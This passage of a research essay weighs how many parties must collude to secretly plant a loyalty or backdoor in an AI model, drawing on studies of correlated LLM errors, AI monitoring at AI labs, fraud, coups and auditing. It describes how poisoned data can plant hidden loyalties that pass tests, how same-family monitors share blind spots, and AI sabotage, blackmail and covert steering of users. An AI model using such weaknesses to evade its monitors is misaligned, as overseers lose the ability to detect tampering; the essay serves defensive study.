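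Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 127 expected if they had failed independently at their individual rates. Eight programs failed together on two of those inputs.

The students had made the same mistakes on their own. For example, each program had to check whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. Four students wrongly assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, but the cosine comparison fails when the computer rounds the numbers. About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and these shared faults turned up at both universities. An earlier experiment had exposed the specification's ambiguities,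 so the specification wasn't to blame.

Critics led by Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA argued that a more disciplined development process would have removed most of these faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that nobody had shown this. They also cited a NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities that reached the same conclusion as theirs, even though one of the critics had taken part in it.

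Voting still helped a lot. A single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million on average, while a group of three voting together failed on about 40. If the failures had been independent, the group would have failed on about 1. A company that multiplied the individual failure rates would therefore have underestimated the group's failure rate by a factor of about 40.

The experiment covered one problem and programs of at most about 1,000 lines, so its exact numbers don't apply to AI. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that writing N versions used to cost about N times as much as writing one, and that people have started experimenting with the method again now that language models write programs cheaply. But if one model writes all the versions, they may be even less independent than the students' programs were.

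### How often language models make the same mistake

Two accurate models will agree on most questions because both are right, so researchers measure how often they agree when both are wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two large sets of multiple-choice results. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Among 349 models on another, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

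After allowing for accuracy, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than models from different companies, by about 7 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and 2 on the smaller one. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time when both were wrong, although neither company had publicly stated any link between them.

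Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also had to separate shared mistakes from shared accuracy. Suppose two models each get 90% of questions right. If their mistakes were independent, both would be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their results would match on 82% by chance. If they actually match on 91%, they are halfway between chance and perfect agreement, which gives a score of 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this kind of score by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounting for each model's confidence.

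They applied it to 130 models and compared each one only with models of similar ability from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. They don't know why, though the trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

They also found that AI judges, models that grade other models' answers, gave higher marks to models that resembled them. One judge from the Chinese Qwen family rated a smaller Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model from Meta 67% correct, even though the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions, 51% to 41%. An AI reviewer might likewise overrate code written by a model similar to itself.

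Several 2026 studies estimate how much a panel of models is really worth. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of r, the panel contains about as much information as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges. Here r was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. As n grows, the result approaches 1 ÷ r, so even a thousand judges like these would be worth fewer than 2.6. This is the same levelling off that common-cause failure produces. All nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 questions, and on those they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independence predicts about 0.02%.

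Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more similar. Kohli estimates that panels of people are about twice as independent as the models, and warns that the results might not carry over to tasks such as code review. Kohli counted the most common choice among 100 people as the right answer, which is debatable for ambiguous sentences. The models on the panel, such as GPT-4o, are also much weaker than the ones companies have now, but Kim and Goel's results suggest that newer models may be even more alike.

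*SynthAVE* (2026) used AI judges to check product data for online shops, and its 21 judge configurations were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The panel still outperformed each individual judge, whereas Kohli's panel did no better than its best member. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. By Kohli's formula, three such models are worth about 1.2 independent ones.

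### Missing the same thing and serving the same person

All these studies measure honest mistakes, which are a different kind of failure from secret loyalty. Two models from rival developers might both overlook a suspicious line of code without either being loyal to the person who put it there. That person would have gotten past both checks but would not have two AI accomplices hiding the change. Two copies of one model would share the same blind spots and any secret loyalty.

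Buying a model from another developer therefore probably protects more against shared loyalties than against shared blind spots. But the models could still share a loyalty, because developers train on much of the same public text, and someone could plant material in it that reaches several of their models. Banerjee and Aarne cite a study of 24 models in which larger ones learned malicious behaviour from small amounts of poisoned data faster than smaller ones.

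Copies of a model can still be useful checks on each other when a misleading document tricks one copy into doing something harmful, because another copy that hasn't read the document may notice. A company that uses copies of one model to review each other's work is protected against some accidents and outside attacks, but has almost no protection against tampering with the model itself.

### How much of the work AI now does

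Fortune (2026) reported in June that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the figure was above 90% by November. It also cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from start to finish after a general request, while people supervised, corrected its course and approved the results. Anthropic says that Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any area the company measured.

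About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August. OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of AI effort for each workday of human effort in November.

AI also does most of the checking. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of AI work a week. Other AI systems filter and summarise the flags, and people then look at about 50 of the transcripts. Pistillo and colleagues infer that the monitors scan 50 to 100 million transcripts a week on the company's most-used internal platform, so a person reviews roughly one in every one to two million. OpenAI's monitors escalated between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 internal coding sessions for review.

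People still set the broad direction of research and decide whether to release a model, so these figures don't show that AI controls what either company does. But people increasingly make those decisions using code, test results and summaries that AI systems have produced.

### What this does to the count

Suppose a change to a model's training data needs someone to draft it, someone to review it and someone to watch the logs afterwards. If a different person fills each role, a covert change would require three compromised parties. If one model fills all three roles, compromising that model is enough, however many copies of it are running. The table assumes that each person checks the work directly.

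| Drafts the change | Reviews it | Watches the logs | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | 3 |
| Model X | Model X | Model X | 1 |
| Model X | A person | Model X | 2 |
| Model X | Model Y, from the same company | A person | 3, or 2 if one executive can have both models retrained |
| Model X | A rival company's model | A person | 3 |

A person who reads only Model X's summary of the change adds much less protection than the third row suggests, because a compromised model can write a summary that misleads her. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI assistant was secretly promoting.

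*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a related weakness. An AI reviewer that sees only the code can check whether the code is consistent but not whether it does what the company wanted. Giving the reviewer a written specification from another source helps and takes little effort. But the students in Virginia and California had a good specification and still made mistakes in the same places, so a reviewer that resembles the author may misread the specification in the same way.

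The number of parties that must be compromised can also fall over time. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that each version of Claude might one day build the next without human involvement. A secret loyalty could then pass from one generation to the next, as in Forethought's example of the chief executive. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI can't yet build its own successor unaided and that reaching that point isn't inevitable.

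### Fewer people who could refuse

As Forethought fears, AI also reduces the number of people a schemer needs by taking over some of their work. If each person has a 20% chance of refusing to help, and their decisions are independent, a scheme that needs ten people has only an 11% chance of getting all of them to agree. A scheme that needs two has a 64% chance, and is also less likely to leak.

This could happen without anyone planning it. According to The Decoder, one of Anthropic's scenarios for the future has companies of 100 people doing the work of 10,000 or more. If one employee in 100 were able to notice a suspicious training job, a company of 10,000 would have 100 potential witnesses and a company of 100 would have one. Even if the smaller company had excellent technical controls and no ill intentions, a later executive with worse intentions would inherit an organisation with hardly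 anyone to object.

The loss is greatest where the AI agents do whatever their operator asks. Whether they do so depends on how the company trains them.

### Could AI systems be the new watchers?

A company could train its models to refuse and report unlawful schemes, including requests to plant a secret loyalty. Such a model might be a better watcher than many employees because it can read every log, owns no shares, and has no career to lose. If every agent refused to help with a covert change, a schemer would need human accomplices or a different model, so AI would have raised the collusion threshold.

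This safeguard would work only if the schemer can't replace or retrain the model. Changing the safeguard should therefore require approval from someone the company's executives don't control, and servers should block any unapproved version.

The company also needs evidence that the safeguard exists. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones researchers had trained to misbehave. Passing such a test is therefore weak evidence that a model would refuse the chief executive.

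A model must also see enough to recognise a scheme, which an agent working on one small task may not, and it must have someone to report the scheme to. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo et al.) lists whistleblowing by AI models alongside sabotage and blackmail as behaviour that could harm an organisation, because a model that covertly sends out information may be leaking secrets. A government agency would have good reason to train this behaviour out of a model that handles classified files, but the same training could make the model stay silent about a real scheme.

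False alarms would also be a problem. If a model reads 50 to 100 million transcripts a week and wrongly reports only one in a million, it will produce 50 to 100 false reports a week. These false reports alone would match or exceed the number of transcripts people at Anthropic now review.

Refusing is therefore probably safer than reporting as a general rule, because a wrongful report to a journalist can't be undone, while a wrongful refusal only delays a task until someone looks into it. Models could still report to one fixed recipient, such as an embedded assessor, through a channel that company executives can't edit. But all the copies of a model would count as one watcher and would add nothing against a scheme that had already compromised that model.

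### Three ways to get some independence back

A company could train a second model separately and use it only as a monitor. If the two models have different base models and different later training, a loyalty planted in one would not necessarily appear in the other. Different base models would also rule out subliminal learning between them. This approach requires a second training run. Using an older model avoids the extra run but may give the company a weaker monitor. In either case, the same company and probably the same executives control both models.

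A model from a rival developer has different owners, which is why Forethought wants governments to buy military AI from several suppliers. But a company that used a rival's model as a check would have to give it access to the company's code and logs. Anthropic withholds some of its secrets even from METR. The company could avoid sending anything out by running an open-weight model on its own computers, but its staff could then alter that copy unless someone else verified it.

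Switching to another developer may also do less for detection than it seems. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open-weight models from five families judge whether claims were true. They use a standard formula for how often two checkers both accept a false claim:

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two checkers' error rates on false claims, and r is the correlation between their errors. With one method of reading the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered r from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both checkers accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly.

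The formula helps explain this. If each checker misses 20% of false claims and r is 0.36, 9.8% of false claims get past both. Lowering r to 0.26 reduces that to 8.2%. Replacing one checker with a model that misses only 10%, with r still at 0.36, reduces it to 6.3%. An accurate monitor from the same family can therefore catch more honest mistakes than a less accurate one from a rival. For secret loyalties, the rival's model may still be the better choice, because the company's own models may both serve the same person.

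Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. If two models both accept a claim and its opposite, both have made a mistake. This test gives only a minimum count of shared errors, because it can't distinguish models that both accept the false claim and reject the true one from models that are both correct. A company could use the test to reject bad pairs of monitors, but not to prove that a pair is good.

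The third option is to keep human teams at certain stages. People are more independent and restore some of the potential objectors that automation removes, but they are slow. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude spends about 80% of its working sessions waiting for human input, and The Decoder reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

As AI gets faster, waiting for people takes up a larger share of a project's time. Suppose people handle stages that originally took a tenth of the time, and AI makes the rest 100 times faster. The whole project then goes only about nine times faster, and the human stages take up 92% of its new total time. Handing those stages to AI at the same speedup would make the whole project 100 times faster, which a company in a close race will find hard to resist.

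Human teams can also fall behind. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the run. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and people kept reviewing 50 a week, they would need nearly two years to finish, though they would presumably work faster in an emergency.

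| Remedy | What it separates | What may still be shared | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separately trained monitor | The weights and later training | Executives, data and blind spots | Another training run, or a weaker monitor |
| Rival developer's model | The company and its executives | Public training data and blind spots | Exposing code and logs, and relying on a competitor |
| Human teams at set stages | The judgement and the willingness to refuse | Managers, and AI-written summaries | Delay, which matters more as AI speeds up |

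A company can use all three, with AI monitors for the millions of routine tasks and people for a short list of decisions. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that this list could include large training runs, deploying a model inside the company, and weakening the oversight of AI agents. Anthropic is considering reserving some decisions for people but hasn't said which. To guard against covert control, the list should also include replacing a monitor and changing what a model will refuse to do, because either one can compromise many later checks at once.

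The people on those teams should see the original evidence as well as the AI's account of it. Pistillo and colleagues propose testing these people by slipping in flawed proposals and recording how many they reject, much as American airport security projects images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens. Apollo Research has run tests like this on AI monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but neither company has published a comparable test of its human reviewers.

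## Does needing accomplices prevent abuse?

A reviewer who would reject a bad proposal is one more person a schemer has to win over or fool. The case for a high collusion threshold assumes that needing accomplices reduces abuse. It might do so by deterring people from trying, defeating their attempts, or exposing schemes that have already succeeded.

Suppose that in one year, insiders at 10 of 1,000 companies try to take covert control of a model. Half of them succeed, and 80% of those are still undiscovered a year later, leaving four hidden schemes. Halving any one of the number of attempts, the success rate or the share that stays hidden would leave two. But exposing a scheme after a year doesn't undo what the model has already done, so deterring or defeating a scheme is worth more than exposing it.

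Nobody has good field data on covert control of AI, and the laboratory experiments on the four-eyes principle gave mixed results. Frauds and coups at least involve real stakes, and researchers have data on thousands of frauds and on decades of coups.

### How often fraudsters work together

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, surveys its members every two years about employees who steal from or cheat their own organisations. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories.

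| People involved | Share of cases | Median loss | Median time to detection | Median loss per month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 51% | $55,000 | 12 months | $4,600 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 | 12 months | $10,400 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 | 12 months | $27,000 |

Of the frauds studied by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), 49% involved at least two people, and those with three or more cost almost six times as much as those with one. ACFE suggests that the losses are higher partly because people who work together can get round controls that would stop one person. If so, many fraudsters manage to find the accomplices they need to get round such controls.

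It's also possible that larger schemes need more people. Someone can pad an expense claim alone, but inflating the price of a factory may take a buyer, a supplier and an engineer. Suppliers took part in 29% of the group frauds. Corruption featured in 45% of all cases, and bribery needs at least two people whatever controls a company has. The losses also overlap a lot. A quarter of the lone frauds cost $250,000 or more, while a quarter of those with three or more people cost $65,000 or less.

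Having to share the money doesn't seem to make fraud unattractive. Three people who split $324,000 equally would get $108,000 each, nearly twice the median for a lone fraudster. If six people split it, each would get about as much as the lone fraudster. This comparison is rough, because what a company loses isn't always what the thieves gain.

None of this shows how many people gave up because they couldn't find an accomplice. Suppose 100 employees of a firm would steal if they could do it alone. The firm then divides the task between two people, and 80 give up while 20 find a partner. Every fraud that investigators find there will involve collusion, even though the rule prevented 80% of the thefts. To measure deterrence, researchers would need to compare similar firms with and without the rule, including firms that had no fraud. ACFE does compare losses at organisations with and without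 18 controls, but separation of duties isn't one of them.

How ACFE collects cases also affects the results. It asks each investigator for the largest case they worked on between January 2024 and September 2025, which probably over-represents group frauds if those tend to be larger. The investigation must have finished, and the investigator must be reasonably sure who did it, so the figures exclude groups that nobody caught or whose members nobody could identify.

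Investigators blamed a lack of internal controls for a third of the fraud cases and an override of existing controls for another 19%. Overrides were about equally common in frauds by ordinary employees, managers and executives. A company that relies only on its rules to count how many people must collude could therefore overestimate the number, even for frauds by junior staff.

### Who gives a fraud away

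The median fraud in the survey lasted 12 months, whether one, two or three people took part. If accomplices were the main source of leaks, larger groups should get caught sooner. For example, if each participant had the same steady chance of giving the fraud away and nothing else could expose it, a median of 12 months for one person would imply six months for two people and four for three.

Larger groups may be better at hiding what they do, which could cancel out the extra risk of a leak. Participants may also rarely be the ones who talk. Confessions exposed only about 1% of the frauds, while tips exposed 43%, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Employees provided 55% of the tips, customers 21% and suppliers 11%. ACFE doesn't separate employees who took part from those who only noticed something, so some tips may have come from accomplices. Still, the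 customers' tips in particular suggest that people outside a scheme often expose it.

If that is right, an extra watcher may be more likely to expose a scheme than an extra accomplice. Each adds one to the number of parties who must collude, but a watcher hasn't done anything wrong and so has less to fear from an investigation.

Watchers also need somewhere to report. Organisations with a formal reporting channel caught frauds after a median of 11 months and lost $100,000, compared with 17 months and $150,000 for those without one. Some of the difference may come from other controls, since large organisations are much more likely to have both a hotline and a full set of these. Whistleblowers who went to a person instead of a formal channel most often chose their direct supervisor. At an AI company, that supervisor may be the person who ordered the suspicious change.

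Rank affected detection time much more than the number of people involved did. Frauds by ordinary employees lasted a median of 8 months, while those by owners and executives lasted 23 months and cost more than nine times as much. Executives also received no internal punishment in 12% of cases, compared with 2% for employees. A company therefore has good reason to worry more about one executive than about three engineers, although these figures don't adjust for the type of fraud, and executives can commit types that are harder to find.

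An even bigger problem for AI is that users may not notice the abuse. A customer may notice a missing delivery or a strange invoice, but a model with a secret loyalty can give its users answers that look fine. The closest match in the survey is probably financial statement fraud, in which people falsify the accounts that others rely on. It made up only 6% of cases, but went undetected for a median of two years and involved a median of $1 million. Even this kind of fraud is easier to detect than a secret loyalty, because an auditor can compare the accounts with bank records.

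### Rival forces and military coups

Failed coups usually become public, so researchers can compare them with successful ones, although they still miss abandoned plots.

Many rulers try to protect themselves against coups by dividing armed force among rival bodies, such as an army, a presidential guard and a militarised police force. Political scientists call this counterbalancing. Hamilton College's interview with the political scientist Erica De Bruin, *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, explains that the rival forces report to the regime separately from the army's commanders and have access to the places plotters would have to seize. Plotters in the army then have to win over these forces, defeat them or hope they stay out of the way.

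*6+1 Questions* (De Bruin, 2021) points out that many earlier studies looked only at rulers who had set up rival forces to counterbalance their armies and had stayed in power, so the studies couldn't show whether the rival forces had kept them there. De Bruin built a dataset of security forces in 110 countries over fifty years, using more than 2,200 documents, memoirs, news stories and other sources.

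In *Preventing Coups d’état*, De Bruin (2018) found that coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who used counterbalancing. But these rulers didn't face fewer attempts, and creating a new force raised the odds of an attempt in the following year.

She also studied 16 coup attempts in detail, 12 of which failed, to find out why rival forces help. One possible reason is that officers in separate organisations rarely meet, so they have trouble planning together without attracting attention. Another is that a rival force may fight back because the new rulers might disband it, or fear that the old ruler will use it to return to power. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, a review of the book that followed, the threat of resistance mattered much more in these cases than difficulty in coordinating.

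This supports Madison's view that dividing power works best between people with something to lose. A collusion threshold counts how many people the plotters must bring together, so it mostly measures how hard it is to coordinate. De Bruin's cases suggest that it matters more whether the people left out would be worse off if the plot succeeded.

Whether a new force makes a ruler safer overall depends on how much it raises the chance of a coup attempt and how much it lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds. The Strategy Bridge notes that nearly half of all coup attempts succeed. Suppose a ruler faces a 4% chance of an attempt each year and half of attempts succeed, so the yearly risk of losing power to a coup is 2%. A new force then doubles the chance of an attempt for one year and permanently lowers the success rate to 30%. The risk rises to 2.4% in the first year and falls to 1.2% in each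 later year. Despite the more dangerous first year, the ruler's total risk over the first two years is lower than it would have been without the new force.

The new force may not cause the extra attempts, since rulers who sense a coup coming have a reason to create such a force. De Bruin acknowledges that her data can't rule this out. The type of force also seems to matter. New militias and intelligence services raised the risk of an attempt in the following year, while new presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant effect. Rival forces also make a coup attempt more likely to turn into a civil war. De Bruin contrasts a bloodless coup in the Dominican Republic in 1963 with one in 1965 that escalated into war.

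### Researchers who find weaker effects

Other studies disagree about which outcomes counterbalancing affects. Jonathan Powell's 2012 article *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* tested the idea that rival forces make a plot harder to coordinate. According to Jin's *Coup-proofing* (2024), Powell found no significant link between the number of effective ground combat organisations and either coup attempts or their success. But Powell also found that countries with paramilitary forces had fewer attempts, and that a smaller share of those attempts succeeded.

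Böhmelt and Pilster (2015), in *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes*, used data from 1975 to 1999 and found almost the reverse of De Bruin's pattern. In their analysis, dividing the military lowered the risk of a coup attempt until there were about two equally strong organisations, after which the risk could rise again. They expected the same pattern for whether coups succeeded but didn't find strong support for it.

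Jerg Gutmann of the University of Hamburg, who reviewed De Bruin's book, wrote that his own research had left him unimpressed with counterbalancing's ability to prevent coups. He thought this was consistent with her findings, but wanted to see whether her results for coup success held up with other measures of counterbalancing. The research he cited includes a study led by Martin Gassebner, which tested 66 possible causes of coups in 164 countries using more than three million versions of the statistical model. Slow economic growth, earlier coups and other political violence stood out as causes.

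*The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which studies the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, finds that sophisticated protection against coups can keep a ruler in office longer without necessarily making officers less inclined to attempt one. Coups became rarer over the period, but the underlying risk remained high even for rulers who lasted a long time.

Researchers disagree partly because they count different things. A small presidential guard might be irrelevant in a count of ground combat forces but decisive if it controls the palace gate. Jin also notes that rulers tend to combine several measures, such as purging officers and putting civilians in charge of ministries, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one.

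In these studies, the evidence that rival forces can defeat coups is stronger than the evidence that they deter them, but neither claim is settled. The studies also give little reason to think that more forces are always better.

### How long a small group can keep a secret

Coup plotters usually need secrecy only until they act, whereas the people behind a secret loyalty may need it for years. Grimes's conspiracy model is the best-known attempt to estimate how long such secrets last. Across the three exposed scandals it used, the estimated chance that any one person would leak the secret in a given year ranged from about 4 to 250 in a million.

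The original paper contained an error. In January 2016, nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a reader's comment on the journal's website, pointed out that the results were wrong wherever the number of conspirators changed over time. The paper had multiplied the leak rate at a given moment by all the time that had passed, as if that rate had applied from the start. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced this with a formula that adds up the rate at every moment:

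L(t) = 1 − e^(−∫₀ᵗ φ(s) ds)

Here L(t) is the chance that the secret has leaked by time t, and φ(s) is the leak rate at an earlier time s.

Suppose the leak rate is 0.1 a year for five years, then falls to 0.01 because most of the conspirators have died. After five years, the chance that the secret has come out is 39%. The original method would put it at 10% after ten years, which is impossible because the chance that a secret has already come out can't fall over time. The corrected method adds 5 × 0.1 and 5 × 0.01 to get 0.55, which gives a chance of 42% after ten years.

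Grimes said that the error didn't affect his conclusions because they relied on groups of constant size. In a corrected example, about 1,328 people with an average age of 40 keep quiet about a single event. At the leak rate most favourable to them, the chance of exposure passes 5% within ten years. That chance is low for such a large group, and tampering with a model would take fewer people.

For an AI company, the correction matters less than the leak rate. People who leave a company still know what they did there, so staff turnover doesn't shrink a conspiracy the way deaths do. They may also be more willing to talk once their manager no longer controls their pay.

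*Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* calls Grimes's study "seriously flawed in multiple ways". It also argues that there is little reason to believe most conspiracies fail, because it is hard to know how many succeed. Estimating a leak rate from exposed scandals has this problem. Suppose there are 100 conspiracies, half with a 20% chance of exposure each year and half with a 1% chance. After five years, about 34 of the leakier half and two or three of the others will have been exposed. Someone who studied only the exposed cases would find that 93% of them came from the leakier half, and might conclude that conspiracies in general are hard to hide.

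This makes Grimes's estimates too high, while his generous counts of who knew each secret make them too low. There's no way to tell which error is larger.

The fraud survey shows how uncertain the leak rate is. If half of all three-person frauds came to light within a year, and only through their participants, each person's leak rate would be about 0.23 a year, roughly 900 times the top of Grimes's range. The table shows what each rate would mean for a group of three.

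| Basis for the estimate | Chance of exposure within one year | Chance of exposure within five years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grimes's lowest rate | 0.001% | 0.006% |
| Grimes's highest rate | 0.075% | 0.37% |
| Detected frauds | 50% | 97% |

The last row is too optimistic for frauds in general because it leaves out those never detected. It also includes exposure by audits and by people who weren't involved. Whichever row is most accurate, a company can make exposure depend less on the conspirators by keeping records and having other people read them.

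### Inside an AI company

Fraud is the closest of these cases to covert control at an AI company. Both involve a few employees who misuse their legitimate access in a workplace where colleagues might notice. But the stakes differ, and a person who wouldn't risk prison for a third of $324,000 might risk it for a share of political power or because they believe in the cause.

Deterrence also depends on whether the schemer has to ask openly for help. A clerk who wants a colleague to approve a false invoice may have to admit that it's false. But an executive at an AI company could tell an engineer that some unusual training data is for a confidential customer, and the engineer might comply without suspecting anything. The executive needs the engineer's help but risks little by asking for it. Companies could make this harder by requiring a written reason for unusual data or training jobs, so that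 an executive would have to put a lie on record, and by letting someone outside the project check whether the reason is true.

To apply De Bruin's findings about defeating coups, a company could ask who would lose their position if someone gained covert control of its models. A safety team that this person planned to dissolve would have a strong reason to resist, as would an outside assessor who expected to lose access. But soldiers who oppose a coup have weapons and can usually see that something is happening, while a safety team has to be given the power to withhold a signature and enough information to know when to use it. If an engineer uses the training data to plant a secret loyalty in a model and the model passes its tests, nobody may ever realise that they need to resist.

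A bigger difference is that rival forces protect the ruler. De Bruin says her book covers traditional military coups, not self-coups, in which a sitting leader seizes more power. An executive who secretly makes a model loyal to himself is closer to the leader of a self-coup. A security team that reports to him might stop a rebellious engineer but do nothing about his own scheme. Her evidence therefore applies best to plots by staff against the company's leaders, and only weakly to plots by the leaders.

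Coup attempts rise after a ruler creates a new force, and something milder may happen in companies. Researchers who resent a new oversight team might look for ways around it, or someone with an existing scheme might hurry to finish before the team is established. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) builds on research suggesting that rulers need to time such changes carefully because the army may retaliate. Applying this to engineers is a stretch, but a company could easily take precautions by keeping its old checks running until the new ones work and looking especially closely at changes made during the handover.

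## Can a check stay independent of those it checks?

Running old and new checks side by side during a handover helps only if the people they cover can't decide when the handover ends. More generally, a checker's independence depends on who holds four powers:

1. Who appoints the checker?
2. Who pays the checker?
3. Who controls what the checker can see?
4. Who can remove the checker or change the rules?

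An executive who holds even one of these powers may not need to bribe anybody. Suppose an assessor earns $1 million a year from a company and expects to keep the work for another five years. If a harsh report would halve the chance of keeping it, writing that report would cost the assessor $2.5 million on average. An executive who controls the records can mislead even an honest checker, because the checker will report what the records show.

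### Auditors chosen by the polluters

The best evidence on how appointment and pay affect an auditor's independence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit. In the ordinary system, each factory chooses and pays its own auditor. The rules looked strict, since audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify anyone who filed false reports.

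*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that 29% of audits in the ordinary system falsely reported readings below the legal limit. According to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, when 59% did. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors presumably skipped some of the measurements.

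Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly put about half of 473 plants under a different system for two years:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
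4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat ones. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the most accurate half 52,500. The average stayed at 45,000.

False reports of compliance fell by 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once (15 of 34 in the second year). Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and still found more truthful reporting under the new one, so the new system hadn't simply attracted more honest auditors.

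About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the others. The dirtiest plants made the biggest cuts, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes had the largest effect, because every plant in the new system got all four. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence that the second year's accuracy pay helped by itself, but they didn't randomise it separately.

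They also argue that each change depended on the others. Without the repeat visits, an auditor could have kept the higher fee and taken a side payment from the plant as well. If plants had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would have stayed valuable despite the visits. And a randomly assigned auditor on the old fee couldn't have afforded to do the measurements. An AI company that let an outside fund pay its assessors but still chose them itself therefore couldn't expect a fixed share of the 80%.

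The new system took control over auditors' appointment, pay and removal away from the plants. The plants kept some control over information because auditors still arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters properly on the day. An AI company that knows which training run an assessor will examine has a similar opportunity.

A bigger difficulty in applying this to AI is that there is no reliable test for a secret loyalty, whereas a second team can remeasure the smoke from a chimney. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative, in which the person in charge changes something at random and sees whether the monitor reports it. Planting tampered models to test whether monitors inspect them would be a similar check for AI.

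### The OpenAI board and Sam Altman

Gujarat's regulator stood behind its auditors. OpenAI's board had no such support in November 2023, when it used the strongest power a board has.

At the time, a non-profit board controlled OpenAI, and its outside directors held no shares in the company. On 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no details. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

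Microsoft soon offered jobs to Altman and to any employees who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed it even though he had voted for the dismissal. Investors also pressed for Altman's return. Within five days he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving the board.

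Many people concluded that the board's power had never been real. It could legally dismiss one person, but it couldn't run an AI company without staff or computers. In their view, the employees and Microsoft together could remove the board, although no document gave them that power.

Others blame the way the board acted. The law firm WilmerHale, which the new board hired to investigate, concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its authority, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety, and criticised the directors for acting without a full inquiry or advance notice to the main parties. The dismissal might have lasted if the board had had a documented case and a successor whom the staff respected.

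Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, gave a different explanation in May 2024. She said Altman had withheld information from the board for years, and that the directors had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. The new board's chair, Bret Taylor, responded by citing WilmerHale's findings. If Toner is right, the directors could remove Altman but did not control what information they received, which would help explain why they had so little to show the staff.

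The employees' motives are also open to dispute. Many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk. They may also have admired Altman or feared that the company would collapse. In their view, they were acting as a check on a board that wouldn't explain itself.

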